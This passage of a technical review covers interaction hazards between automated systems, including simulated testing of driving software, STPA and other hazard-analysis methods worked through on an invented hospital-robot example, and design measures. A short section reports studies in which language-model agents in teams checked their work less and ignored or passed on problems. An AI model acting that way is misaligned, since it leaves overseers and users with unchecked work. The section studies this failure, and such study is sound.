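Huai and colleagues built DoppelTest, a tool that runs a separate copy of Apollo in every vehicle so that all the vehicles react to each other. Pedestrians still follow a script. In 240 hours, on a simulated street in Sunnyvale, California, DoppelTest found 165 scenarios with a collision or other violation. The researchers reviewed them all by hand and discarded 42 in which a pedestrian had walked into a slow-moving car that had the right of way. They sorted the other 123 into eight kinds of fault.

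| Fault in the Apollo car | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Reacts too late when something nearby changes direction | 41 |
| Fails to plan around something moving slowly into its path | 19 |
| Wrongly predicts where something will go | 12 |
| Crosses into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle and hits a vehicle on its return | 9 |
| Goes ahead of a vehicle at a junction when it should give way | 2 |
| Rolls through a stop sign | 33 |
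| Drives on at a red light after stopping on the line | 5 |
| Fails to find a route that exists | 2 |

The rolling stops, red lights and missing routes make up 40 of the 123 cases, and a car could make these mistakes on an empty road. The 19 cases with slow objects resemble Talos's difficulty with slow vehicles, although Apollo had the objects' exact positions.

One of the collisions involved three cars. A green car had stopped in its lane, so a yellow car behind it pulled out into the oncoming lane to pass. A red car was approaching in that lane, and the yellow car gave way by stopping on the centre line. This blocked the red car, so it tried to pass the yellow car by crossing the centre line in the other direction. The green car was in the way, and the red car stopped on the line too. With the red car no longer approaching, the yellow car resumed its return to its own lane. By then the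 green car was moving at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the yellow car hit it.

The yellow car should have checked the lane it was entering, and Huai and colleagues suggest more caution at that point. But the mistake had consequences only because the red and green cars had also changed their behavior. A scripted red car would have kept going or stayed where it was, so the same sequence would probably not have occurred.

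Huai and colleagues argue that if the same software drives every vehicle, any violation between them must be a bug in that software. This is reasonable when one company owns all the copies, because it can change how they behave together. It would not hold for cars from different companies, because each company could argue that its own car had responded sensibly, and someone would have to decide which one should change.

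### Searching for interactions

Random starting positions waste much of the simulator's time on cars that never come near each other. DoppelTest and EVITA (built by Cavaleri and colleagues) both use a genetic algorithm, which breeds new scenarios from the ones that score best.

EVITA starts with ten random scenarios on a fixed map. Each scenario lists every car's starting position, speed and destination, and the timing of any traffic lights. EVITA runs them and gives each one three scores:

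- the number of interactions, which should be high
- how much the mix of interactions differs from earlier scenarios, which should also be high
- the number of cars, which should be low so that an engineer can understand what happened

A scenario ranks below another that is at least as good on all three scores and better on one. To combine two scenarios, EVITA cuts each one's list of cars at a random point and joins the first part of one list to the last part of the other. It also makes random changes, such as moving a car up to 50 m along the road, changing its destination lane, or adding or removing a car. It then runs the new scenarios and repeats the cycle until time runs out.

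The method depends on a definition of interaction that a computer can check. EVITA records one when a car has changed its planned path and something nearby probably caused the change. Apollo's planning software outputs a message with the reason for a change, so EVITA can read it directly. FrenetiX, the other driving software in the study, produces a new plan every tenth of a second whether or not anything has happened. For FrenetiX, EVITA compares each plan with the previous one:

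D = Σ ‖p_old(t) − p_new(t)‖

Here p_old(t) and p_new(t) are the car's positions at future time t under the old and new plans, and the bars mean the distance between them. If the new plan moved the car by half a metre at each of 20 future times, D would be 10 m. When D exceeds a threshold, EVITA checks whether another vehicle is close enough to explain the change. This check may blame the wrong cause, since a car can change its plan for an unrelated reason while another vehicle is nearby. Cavaleri and colleagues inspected a sample and judged the effect of such errors negligible.

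EVITA measures variety by counting the changes in each of eight directions, such as left or backwards. If one scenario has one change to the left and four backwards, and another has four to the left and none backwards, the distance between them is 5 (√(3² + 4²)). A scenario's variety score is its distance from the most similar earlier scenario.

Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest on six maps. On five motorway and suburban maps with FrenetiX, EVITA found more interactions and more kinds of collision. They counted two collisions as different kinds if the cars touched at a different point, speed or angle. On the Sunnyvale map with Apollo, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 kinds, and DoppelTest found 30 collisions of 4 kinds. EVITA's scenarios were also simpler. On the FrenetiX maps, most of them had two to four cars, while most of DoppelTest's had five to eight.

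The EVITA paper concludes that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The FrenetiX results fit this conclusion, but the Apollo results do not, because DoppelTest produced slightly more kinds of interaction than EVITA with Apollo but far fewer kinds of collision. EVITA's advantage with Apollo must have come from something else, perhaps its smaller scenarios.

Most collisions in both sets of tests had relative speeds of around 10 or 20 km/h. That is faster than the 4 mph (about 6 km/h) at which a Waymo touched a delivery robot in West Hollywood, but still slow for a road crash. The simulations did not estimate injuries.

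### Deadlocks

A search that looks for collisions may overlook cars that stop safely and never move again. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STCLocker*, describe a search for deadlocks, which they define with a wait-for graph. The graph has a point for each car and an arrow from car i to car j, written i → j, if car i is waiting for car j to move. A deadlock exists when the arrows form a closed loop:

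i₁ → i₂ → … → iₖ → i₁

Suppose car 1 is driving straight through an intersection and car 2 is about to turn left across its path. If only car 1 stops, the graph contains 1 → 2. Car 2 turns, the arrow disappears, and car 1 drives on. If each car stops to let the other go first, the graph contains both 1 → 2 and 2 → 1. These form a loop, so neither car will move unless something changes. If car 3 is queuing behind car 1, the graph also contains 3 → 1. Car 3 is outside the loop but cannot move until the loop breaks.

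Driving software does not usually report which car it is waiting for, so STCLocker infers the arrows from movement. It draws i → j if car i has been almost motionless for about five seconds and the path predicted for it before it stopped conflicts with car j's predicted path. A car stopped at an empty junction has no arrow.

To provoke deadlocks, STCLocker finds points where the cars' routes cross and adjusts the starting times so that the cars arrive together. If car 1 reaches the crossing point after 12 seconds and car 2 after 8, it starts car 1 two seconds earlier and car 2 two seconds later, so both should arrive after 10. It can also add a car, choosing the random candidate whose route crosses the others most often. Scenarios score well if they have many crossing points and if two cars reach one of them slowly and at nearly the same time.

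Cheng and colleagues used the simulator CARLA to test two kinds of driving software, Roach, which learned to drive by trial and error, and OpenCDA, which has separate modules and lets cars communicate. The tests covered a four-way intersection, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge. The researchers watched recordings of the deadlocks a program flagged and confirmed those that were real. The table gives totals for the four locations, averaged over five repetitions.

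| Driving software | Search method | Flagged deadlocks | Confirmed deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Random | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Roach | DoppelTest | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Roach | STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| OpenCDA | Random | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| OpenCDA | DoppelTest | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| OpenCDA | STCLocker | 122.8 | 48.2 |

STCLocker clearly found more deadlocks than the other methods, but its advantage with OpenCDA falls from 2.3 times to about 1.7 times when only confirmed deadlocks are counted. The evidence is weak for Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that Roach cooperates better than OpenCDA. They base it on STCLocker flagging only about half as many deadlocks with Roach, but the confirmed numbers are almost equal.

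The OpenCDA results also suggest that communication alone does not prevent deadlocks. In one case at the motorway merge, a car slowed to join a group of cars travelling together, and the leader of the group slowed to avoid it. Each then waited for the other. A radio link would therefore have helped in the October 2026 standoff in Austin only if the cars also had a rule for who goes first.

STCLocker could easily have missed the Austin standoff, because it counts a car as waiting only if the car's speed stays close to zero, and the cars in Austin kept moving.

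### Competing functions in one car

Engineers had already used similar searches on functions inside a single car. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) studied two versions of a partly self-driving system from the company IEE. Each combined adaptive cruise control, emergency braking, pedestrian protection and traffic sign recognition. All four could operate the brakes and the throttle, so another component selected which command to use. If emergency braking sent a command to stop while cruise control sent one to match the speed of the car ahead, this component might select the cruise control command and cause a crash.

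The search tool, FITEST, varied the cars' positions and speeds, a pedestrian's path, a traffic sign's location and the thickness of fog. It favoured scenarios in which the deciding component replaced a function's command with a less safe one, such as braking less hard, and in which the car came close to breaking a safety rule.

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues counted a violation as an interaction failure only if it disappeared when the function responsible for that safety rule ran alone in the same scenario. This test is strict because it rules out faults in the function itself. An equivalent check in traffic would replay a collision with one of the cars following a script, as in EVITA's opening example.

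In 12-hour runs, FITEST found an average of 5.9 interaction failures in one version of the system and 7.2 in the other. A search that aimed only to run every branch of the deciding component's program did so, but found an average of just 0.4 and 1.8. Tests can therefore run all of the code and still miss failures in how its functions work together. IEE's engineers reviewed four failures that the researchers had picked at random. They agreed that all four came from interactions and said they had not known about them.

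The same group later built a tool that repairs such conflicts. *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) reports that the tool resolved the failures in two industrial systems in less than 16 hours. It could do this because one program decided between the functions, but two companies' cars on a street have no such program to repair.

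### Teams of language-model agents

Two studies from November 2026 examine cooperation between agents based on large language models. Neither tested physical machines, so they are only indirect evidence about robots or home devices.

*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) is about diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. Psychologists have studied it in bystanders at emergencies since the 1960s. On software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked their work less than single agents did and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did. A Milstar satellite was similarly lost after each group of human testers assumed another group was testing the software with the actual data.

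In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings with shared resources. Users as a group did worse when each had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. The result is relevant to a home with assistants from two companies, although a real home would add delays and physical effects that the simulations lack.

### Identical software and ideal sensors

In each scenario of the driving tests with several automated cars, those cars all ran copies of the same program. The tests are therefore more like a meeting between two Waymos than one between a Waymo and a Zoox. Copies have the same reaction times and follow the same rules, which could make some failures more likely, such as repeated attempts to enter the same lane at the same moment. But copies share assumptions that different programs might not. A test with two copies of Talos could not have revealed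 the mismatch of assumptions that contributed to its collision with Cornell's robot Skynet.

Mixed tests are technically possible. Roach and OpenCDA both run in CARLA, so researchers could put them on the same simulated road. But to study the robotaxis that now meet in Austin, they would need current versions of the companies' own driving software. Cavaleri and colleagues used the copy of Apollo from the DoppelTest study, so their 2026 results do not show how Baidu's newer software drives.

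The simulated cars also had unrealistically good information. In DoppelTest, each copy of Apollo received the exact position and outline of every other vehicle. Cheng and colleagues likewise took objects' positions directly from the simulator, to separate errors in decisions from errors in perception. Sensor errors therefore did not cause the collisions and deadlocks in these tests. But the simulations leave out noisy measurements like Skynet's and hazards that act through the sensors, such as one robot's infrared light blinding another.

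### Unknown frequency

A search finds scenarios by making unlikely events happen, so its results do not show how often those scenarios would occur on a real road. Suppose two cars deadlock at a junction only if they arrive within half a second of each other. If the gap between arrivals were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 seconds, one encounter in 40 would meet this condition, whereas STCLocker tries to reduce the gap to zero every time.

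Random placement produced an average of 21.8 confirmed deadlocks with OpenCDA, so not all deadlocks required careful timing. But the random scenarios also put several automated cars at a single junction or merge, which is still uncommon on most streets.

The number of failures also depends on how long the search runs and how it counts repeats. DoppelTest found 41 scenarios with the same kind of fault, a late reaction to a change of direction, and would probably have found more in another 240 hours. Dividing that count by the hours of simulation would not give a crash rate.

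To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how often each scenario's conditions arise in traffic, but public data do not even show how often robotaxis meet each other.

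## Methods of hazard analysis and trials of them

Simulated tests need working software, but engineers can use hazard analysis to look for interaction hazards while a design exists only as drawings and descriptions. With the older methods, they look for failures or departures from the intended design, while with STPA they look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, even if every part works. In several trials, analysts found more problems when they used STPA, but most of the trials were small and STPA's developers took part in some.

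### A hospital corridor

In this invented example, a robot delivers medicines to hospital wards. On its way to the lift, it passes through a fire door that magnets normally hold open. When the fire alarm sounds, it cuts the current to the magnets and the door swings shut. The alarm also sends the lift to the ground floor and stops it from taking calls. The robot communicates with the lift by radio but has no connection to the alarm.

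The robot's program makes it stop whenever something blocks its route. One night, the alarm sounds while the robot is halfway through the doorway. Its sensors detect the door swinging towards it, and it stops. The door comes to rest against the robot, and smoke drifts through the gap into a ward where some patients cannot get out of bed, even though the robot, the door, the lift and the alarm have all met their specifications.

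### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the parts of a system, the ways each part could fail, and the causes and effects of each failure. They then score each failure for severity (S), likelihood of occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D). Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, give the formula for the resulting risk priority number:

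RPN = S × O × D

Suppose the hospital's analysts score a seized drive motor on scales from 1 to 10. They give it 2 for occurrence, 4 for detection and 9 for severity, because the robot could stop in the fire doorway. The risk priority number is 72. A better motor might lower the occurrence score to 1 and the risk priority number to 36.

The analysts have identified the blocked door only as an effect of a broken motor. Even with a perfect motor, the robot would block the door whenever the alarm went off while it was in the doorway. Stopping for an obstacle is one of the robot's functions, so it does not appear in a list of failures. Shefa and Topcu consider FMEA ill-suited to problems that arise from unforeseen interactions between components. FMEA remains useful for ordinary faults, such as a magnet that sticks and doesn't release the door.

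### Fault trees

With a fault tree, analysts work backwards from an unwanted event to its possible causes. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, trace the method to Bell Laboratories, where engineers developed it in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile. The analysts join the causes with "and" and "or". A small tree for the hospital might be

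door open during a fire = magnet sticks OR (robot in doorway AND robot stops)

Minimum cut sets are the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the unwanted event. This tree has two, one containing only the stuck magnet and the other containing the robot's position and its decision to stop.

A fault tree can also give a probability. Suppose the magnet sticks in one alarm out of 1,000. The robot goes through the doorway 60 times a day and takes four seconds each time, so it is in the doorway for 240 of the day's 86,400 seconds. An alarm at a random moment therefore has a 1 in 360 chance of sounding while the robot is there. If the robot always stops, the door stays open in about one alarm out of 265 (1/1,000 + 1/360).

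An analyst who left out the robot would calculate one in 1,000, almost four times too low. The method allows analysts to add a branch for the robot, but those who are looking for failures have little reason to think of it.

### HAZOP guide words

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. A team applies a fixed set of guide words to each flow in the design to help them imagine how it could depart from what the designers intended. The table shows four guide words applied to one interface in the hospital, the lift's message instructing the robot to enter.

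| Guide word | Departure | Possible cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No message arrives | The alarm has sent the lift to the ground floor | The robot waits where it is, which may be the fire doorway if the lobby is full |
| More | Two messages arrive | Two lifts answer the same call | The robot sets off for one lift, then turns back across the lobby |
| Late | The message arrives as the lift doors start to close | Radio interference | The robot stops between the doors and the lift cannot leave |
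| Other than | The robot receives a message meant for another robot | Both robots have the same identification number | Two robots drive into one lift |

The first row comes close to the accident. If the team asked where the robot waits, they would find that it can block the fire door without any part failing. But in this row the robot blocks the door because it is waiting for a lift, not because it stopped for a moving door, as it did in the accident. No row covers the door, which sends the robot no message. The door and the robot affect each other only through physical contact, so a team that worked through the defined interfaces could finish without considering them together.

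Other versions of the method suit robots better. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) applies guide words to descriptions of how a person uses a robot. In one example of the guide word "other than", a robot that helps patients stand up has enough battery charge, but its software reads the charge as too low. The robot does not start, which confuses the patient.

Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, used a related method called SHARD, whose guide words are omission, commission, early, late and value. They combined it with STPA to analyse MammoBot, a two-armed prototype that supports patients with little upper-body strength during breast X-rays. Many of the hazards they found came from actions at the wrong time or a misunderstanding of the system's state, rather than from failed components.

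*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) replaces guide words with questions about each exchange between a person and an AI system. One question is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. In the paper's invented example, an assistant for air traffic controllers keeps changing its recommended landing order.

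### STPA in four steps

STPA rests on the view that accidents result from inadequate control, so the analysis centres on who or what issues commands.

**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. For the hospital, one loss and two hazards are enough:

- L-1: Someone is killed or injured.
- H-1: A fire door is open during a fire.
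- H-2: The robot is too close to a person to avoid a collision.

H-1 does not mention a cause. It covers a stuck magnet, a wedge under the door and a robot in the doorway.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. A table can hold the same information, with a column for what each controller's process model leaves out.

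| Controller | Commands | Feedback | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm | Release the door; send the lift down | Smoke detectors | Whether the doorway is clear |
| Lift | Move; admit the robot | Its own position; the alarm signal | Where the robot is waiting |
| Robot | Drive; stop | Distance sensors; lift messages | Whether the alarm is sounding |
| Ward staff | Push the robot away by hand | What they can see and hear | Whether a door out of sight has shut |

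The last column already shows a problem. The alarm acts on the door and the robot acts in the doorway, but neither has information about the other.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then take each command and consider four ways it could be unsafe. Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, recommends a fixed wording that includes the controller, the type of problem, the command and the context. One of his examples is a car's computer that commands a shift into park while the car is moving. For the robot's command to stop, the four types might be:

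| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The robot does not stop when a person steps into its path | H-2 |
| Given | The robot stops in a fire doorway while the alarm is sounding | H-1 |
| Wrong time or order | The robot stops to wait for the lift before it has cleared the doorway, and the alarm sounds | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | The robot stays in the doorway after its path has cleared, while the alarm is sounding | H-1 |

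The second row describes the accident. The analysts identified it without assuming that anything had failed, because they had to consider when a normal command would be dangerous. They would also identify it by analyzing the alarm's commands, since releasing the door is unsafe if the robot is in the way.

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe control action could happen. The robot might stop in the doorway because it has no information about the alarm and treats the door like any other obstacle. It might receive the alarm signal too late, or use a map that does not mark fire doors. A nurse might press its stop button. STPA also covers ordinary failures, so the analysts look for cases in which the robot issues the right command but nothing happens, for example because the battery is flat.

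### From an unsafe action to a constraint

Negating the second row gives a first constraint, that the robot must not stop in a fire doorway while the alarm is sounding. This conflicts with the need to stop for people. Thomas's doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2013), introduced a procedure that can expose such conflicts. The analyst lists every combination of the relevant conditions and notes for each whether it would be hazardous for the controller to give the command, and whether it would be hazardous not to.

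In the hospital, the alarm is sounding or silent, the robot is in the doorway or elsewhere, and its path is clear, blocked by an object or blocked by a person. That makes 12 combinations (2 × 2 × 3). If the alarm is sounding, the robot is in the doorway and a person is in front of it, both choices are hazardous. Stopping holds the door open, and driving on hits the person. A rule about when to stop cannot solve this, so the constraint also has to limit when the robot may enter the doorway:

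*The robot must not enter a fire doorway unless there is room for it on the far side. If the alarm sounds while the robot is in the doorway, the robot must be clear of the door within three seconds, unless a person is in its way.*

The three-second limit is invented, and a real hospital would derive it from how fast the door closes. A specific number lets someone test the robot against the constraint. The robot also cannot meet the requirement in the second sentence without information about the alarm, so the constraint reveals a connection missing from the original design.

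### Extensions for several decision-makers

Basic STPA analyzes one command at a time, but the hospital's hazard depends on two commands, and nobody has decided how to coordinate them. Two doctoral theses at MIT, both supervised by Leveson, extend the method to such cases.

*Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (Johnson, 2017) adds steps for examining how poor coordination between decision-makers can lead to unsafe commands. Its guidance lists four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination to check. An analyst at the hospital would have to consider whether the alarm and the robot have any shared arrangement for the doorway, and would find that they have none.

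Johnson tried the extended method on a plan to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside military and civil traffic, and reported hazardous scenarios and recommendations that were not in the official hazard analysis. A companion method for investigating accidents also added to the findings of the official reports when it was applied to a 2003 incident in which a Patriot missile hit a friendly aircraft.

In *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), Kopeikin looks for unsafe combinations of commands. During a fire, the alarm either releases the door or does not, and the robot either leaves the doorway or stays. The only safe combination of the four is for the alarm to release the door and the robot to leave.

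Each extra command doubles the number of combinations, and Kopeikin's algorithm keeps the number manageable by working at a more abstract level. In a hospital with six robots, for instance, an analyst could first consider whether any robot is in the doorway, and later which one.

The procedure also covers gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. The hospital has a gap because nobody is responsible for keeping the doorway clear. A transfer occurs when a nurse takes manual control of the robot and then releases it, perhaps while it is still in the doorway.

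Kopeikin applied the method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. In both theses, the person who invented the method also ran the trial. A second analysis usually adds something to a first, so more of the earlier analysis might also have turned up new causes. Others have begun to use the methods. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues used Johnson's extension at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment to turn coordination problems in simulator sessions into design constraints (*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, 2026).

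### Redmond's chains of inputs and outputs

Redmond's method leaves much of the search for hazardous combinations to a computer. The analyst describes each system separately by its inputs, its outputs and the accidents it can have, and uses guide words to identify how each input or output could go wrong. The analyst then records which faulty inputs lead to which faulty outputs or accidents, and which internal failures produce a faulty output. A program joins the outputs of one system to the matching inputs of the next and reports every chain that ends in an accident.

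For the hospital, the descriptions might include these links:

- Alarm: smoke → "go to the ground floor"
- Lift: "go to the ground floor" → no "enter" message
- Robot: no "enter" message → robot waits in the fire doorway

The program would join them into a chain from the smoke to the blocked door. The person who described the robot would not have needed to know about the alarm. This helps when different companies supply the systems, because each could describe its own product. However, the program would not find the simpler accident in which the robot stops for the swinging door unless someone had listed the door's movement as an input to the robot.

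The number of chains grows quickly with their length. If each faulty output can affect three other systems, there are three chains with one link and 243 (3⁵) with five. Long chains are usually less likely, because every link has to pass the fault on. If each link did so one time in ten, a fault would get through five links one time in 100,000. Redmond combined probabilities expressed as verbal categories rather than exact figures, and used a worst-case estimate for long chains to assess the remaining risk.

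Redmond wrote a demonstration program and applied it to the US Ballistic Missile Defense System, a network of radars, interceptors and command centres. The program produced a preliminary list of hazards, and Redmond then added another system to the network to see how the results would change. The study showed that the program could analyse a large military network. Redmond did not compare the list with one that analysts had produced another way, so the study gives little indication of how many hazards the program missed.

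### Comparative trials

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, wrote in 2018 that many evaluations had compared it with older methods. They said that in all of them, analysts using STPA found every scenario the older methods had found and many more, with much less time and money. Trials by other researchers support only part of this claim.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment at the University of Stuttgart with 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system. The systems were train doors, anti-lock brakes and TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system involved in the Überlingen collision. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, after which each group agreed on a list of software safety requirements.

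| Method | Share of requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which usually means the share of all existing items that a method finds. But the three averages add up to exactly 100 percent, so each appears to be one method's share of a combined total that still includes duplicates. If all three groups had written identical lists, each method would have scored 33 percent. The figures therefore show that the students wrote longer lists with STPA, but not how much the lists overlapped or how many requirements all three methods missed.

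STPA took the most time, contrary to Leveson and Thomas's claim about cost. But it also produced longer lists, and the students wrote roughly 10 percent more requirements per minute with STPA than with FMEA. Each average comes from only three lists, and professional analysts might do better with the methods they already know. The Stuttgart researchers were independent of MIT, but a member of their group was developing software for STPA.

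Sulaman and co-authors applied FMEA to a car's forward collision avoidance system and got results similar to those of their earlier STPA analysis of the same system. This counts against the claim that STPA always reveals many more problems. It is still consistent with the claim that STPA helps most with interactions, since the system was a single product whose faults an FMEA team could examine part by part.

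Leveson considers a 2022 trial at a fertilizer plant the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team had analysed its carbon dioxide removal system and recommended 436 actions. The team missed the need to close a gas supply valve when another unit shut down automatically, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team later used STPA with only the information available before the plant opened. They knew nothing about the fire, but they identified its causes and the corrections the plant had since made. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time.

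The result is impressive, but the choice of plant favoured STPA. The researchers picked a system with an incident that HAZOP had already missed, so HAZOP could not have done better on that point. A fair test would also include incidents that a HAZOP team had predicted, to see whether an STPA team would miss any of them. Both teams found ordinary problems such as blocked valves, but Leveson gives no number of STPA findings to compare with the 436 actions. John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, also appears to be one of the trial's authors.

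Leveson now describes the evidence for STPA more cautiously than the 2018 handbook did. She writes that very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP exist, that many have weaknesses, and that researchers still need to compare the costs. One weakness is that the teams using STPA often have little experience, which puts the method at a disadvantage.

STPA also did better in two broader comparisons. In a 2014 review for the Finnish research centre VTT, Teikari reported that analysts had used it to find faults that older methods had missed in some systems. Norwegian researchers preferred it to functional hazard analysis in *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, which deals with several interacting software-intensive systems.

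STPA probably helps analysts find more problems with software, people and interactions, at least if they have enough training. The evidence does not justify giving up the older methods, and Stefanakos and colleagues had good reason to use two methods together. The students' three systems, the car and the fertilizer plant each had a clear boundary and a single owner or maker, so they do not represent well a home or street where nobody is in charge of the whole.

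### Language models as analysts

STPA is repetitive, so it seems a good task for a language model. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, built a free tool that uses language models for parts of the analysis. They tested it on real STPA models made by engineers and researchers and reported high accuracy.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, had five language models carry out the whole procedure for a car's emergency brakes, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. Each model first proposed the controllers and commands. Ordinary software then created a blank entry for each of the four types of unsafe action under every combination of controller and command, and the model had to fill in each entry or explain why it did not apply.

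The results still varied widely between models. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Both models are now old, and a longer list is not necessarily better, since some entries may be wrong or trivial. When Tetteh and colleagues repeated the analyses with different random seeds for four of the models, the number each model listed usually varied by 12 percent or less.

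An analysis can be incomplete even when every blank is filled in. If a model left the fire alarm out of the hospital's control structure, the software would create no entries for the alarm, and the analysis could miss the hazard even if every entry were correct. Tetteh and colleagues' tool rejects reports whose text describes them as "complete", as well as constraints with vague words such as "adequate" or "timely".

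Language models can also invent facts. On 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as made-up citations, models had an average safety score of 1.03 out of 2 without special instructions and 1.85 when given 21 principles for good analysis. The test did not measure whether the models found the hazards that experienced engineers would find.

### Dependence on the analyst

Analysts can also produce different analyses of the same system. At the hospital, one analyst might include the robot in the control structure for fire safety, while another might treat it as just equipment in the corridor and would probably miss the accident. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) accept that different analysts would plausibly identify different control structures and hazards. They consider this normal for methods based on judgement,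 and think the benefit of a fixed procedure is that others can inspect those judgements.

This defence is fair, because the older methods have the same weakness. Shefa and Topcu say that FMEA depends on subjective judgement, and Stefanakos and colleagues note that SHARD works only if analysts apply its guide words with imagination. In 2013, Thomas described earlier use of STPA as ad hoc. The fixed wording for unsafe control actions and the lists of combinations reduce the variation, but the analyst still decides which systems to include.

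### Probability

STPA does not give the probability of an accident, although the US military standard requires one in a hazard record. Leveson and Thomas argue that probabilities suit events that follow a statistical pattern, as failures of physical parts often do, and that software and people do not behave this way. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that a cell would release gas once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

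That example is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but the hospital still has to decide which hazards to deal with first. Part of the risk is measurable, because the robot's program is predictable and analysts could use its movement records to measure how much time it spends in each doorway. They could use STPA to discover that a robot that is working correctly can block the door, then add that branch to a fault tree and calculate how often this would happen during an alarm. The 1 in 360 chance would be roughly right if alarms were equally likely at any time of day, but too low if fires and deliveries both tended to happen during the day.

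### Completeness

No method can prove that an analysis has found every hazard, but the hospital could roughly estimate how many are missing by having two teams work independently. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and the other finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The second team found 60 percent of the first team's hazards (18/30). If it also found 60 percent of all the hazards, there are about 40 in total (24/0.6). Together the teams have found 36, so about four are missing.

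The estimate is too low if some hazards are hard for everyone to notice, as interaction hazards probably are. It also depends on deciding when two entries describe the same hazard. Tetteh and colleagues found that a program comparing entries by meaning matched 43 to 61 percentage points more of them than one comparing only their words. Trials that report the overlap between two hazard lists have the same problem.

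### Missing design data

The hospital may be unable to complete the analysis because each supplier holds part of the information. The robot's maker has the rules for stopping, the lift company has the message format, and the fire alarm installer has the list of doors. STPA partly avoids this problem because analysts can start with a general description of who controls what, before they have a detailed design.

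Analysts can also report gaps in the available information as findings. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to the use of AI coding agents inside a typical AI company, using only public documents. They found four important responsibilities, including the authority to pause the agents, that the documents did not assign to anyone. Companies might have assigned them privately, so Carlucci and colleagues reported each gap as missing information rather than as proof that no one was responsible.

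The hospital could do the same by writing down that it does not know whether the robot's map marks fire doors. It could then ask the supplier before buying the robot.

The supplier's answer may go out of date. Stefanakos and colleagues warn that an analysis of a design loses much of its value if the finished system differs from that design. If a software update changed where the robot waits for the lift, the hospital would need to learn of the change and repeat that part of the analysis.

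## Design and runtime measures

A hospital that finds its delivery robot can block a fire door can remove the interaction, for example by sending the robot along another route, or keep the route and coordinate the robot with the fire alarm. Removal is usually safer because nothing has to work correctly when the alarm sounds, but it requires extra space or time, or giving up a useful function. Most recent research is about coordination, and most of its evidence comes from simulations.

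### Separation

Separation in space keeps two systems from affecting each other at all, as when sprinklers are on a separate pipe branch from a leak detector. Separation in time lets two systems use the same place at different hours, as when a cleaning robot runs at night and a delivery robot runs by day. Separation in time works only if someone controls both schedules, so it can't prevent conflicts with unscheduled events such as fire alarms.

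The layout of a building can prevent many conflicts. *A Traffic Management System for Large and Heterogeneous Vehicles* (Bonetti, Proia and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of controlling automated guided vehicles, which carry pallets along fixed routes, in models of three factories. In the factory with one-way lanes, 20 vehicles had one or two deadlocks in about ten hours under every method. In a factory with narrow two-way corridors, ten vehicles had four to eleven. The one-way factory also had about seven times the floor area, so the lanes may not account for the whole difference.

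Separation can also begin after a fault. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (2026) describes a warehouse control system that closes the area around a problem and plans new routes around it, while unaffected robots keep working. In one version, robots heading for the closed area follow an anticlockwise escape path. The method provably avoids collisions if the robots keep a minimum distance apart, but that distance limits how many can work on the floor.

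### Interlocks

An interlock prevents an action unless some condition holds. In the swimming pool with two chemical pumps, a flow switch could cut the power to both pumps whenever the water stops circulating, so that they could not produce chlorine gas. At the hospital, an interlock could keep the robot out of the fire doorway unless the alarm is silent and there is room on the far side.

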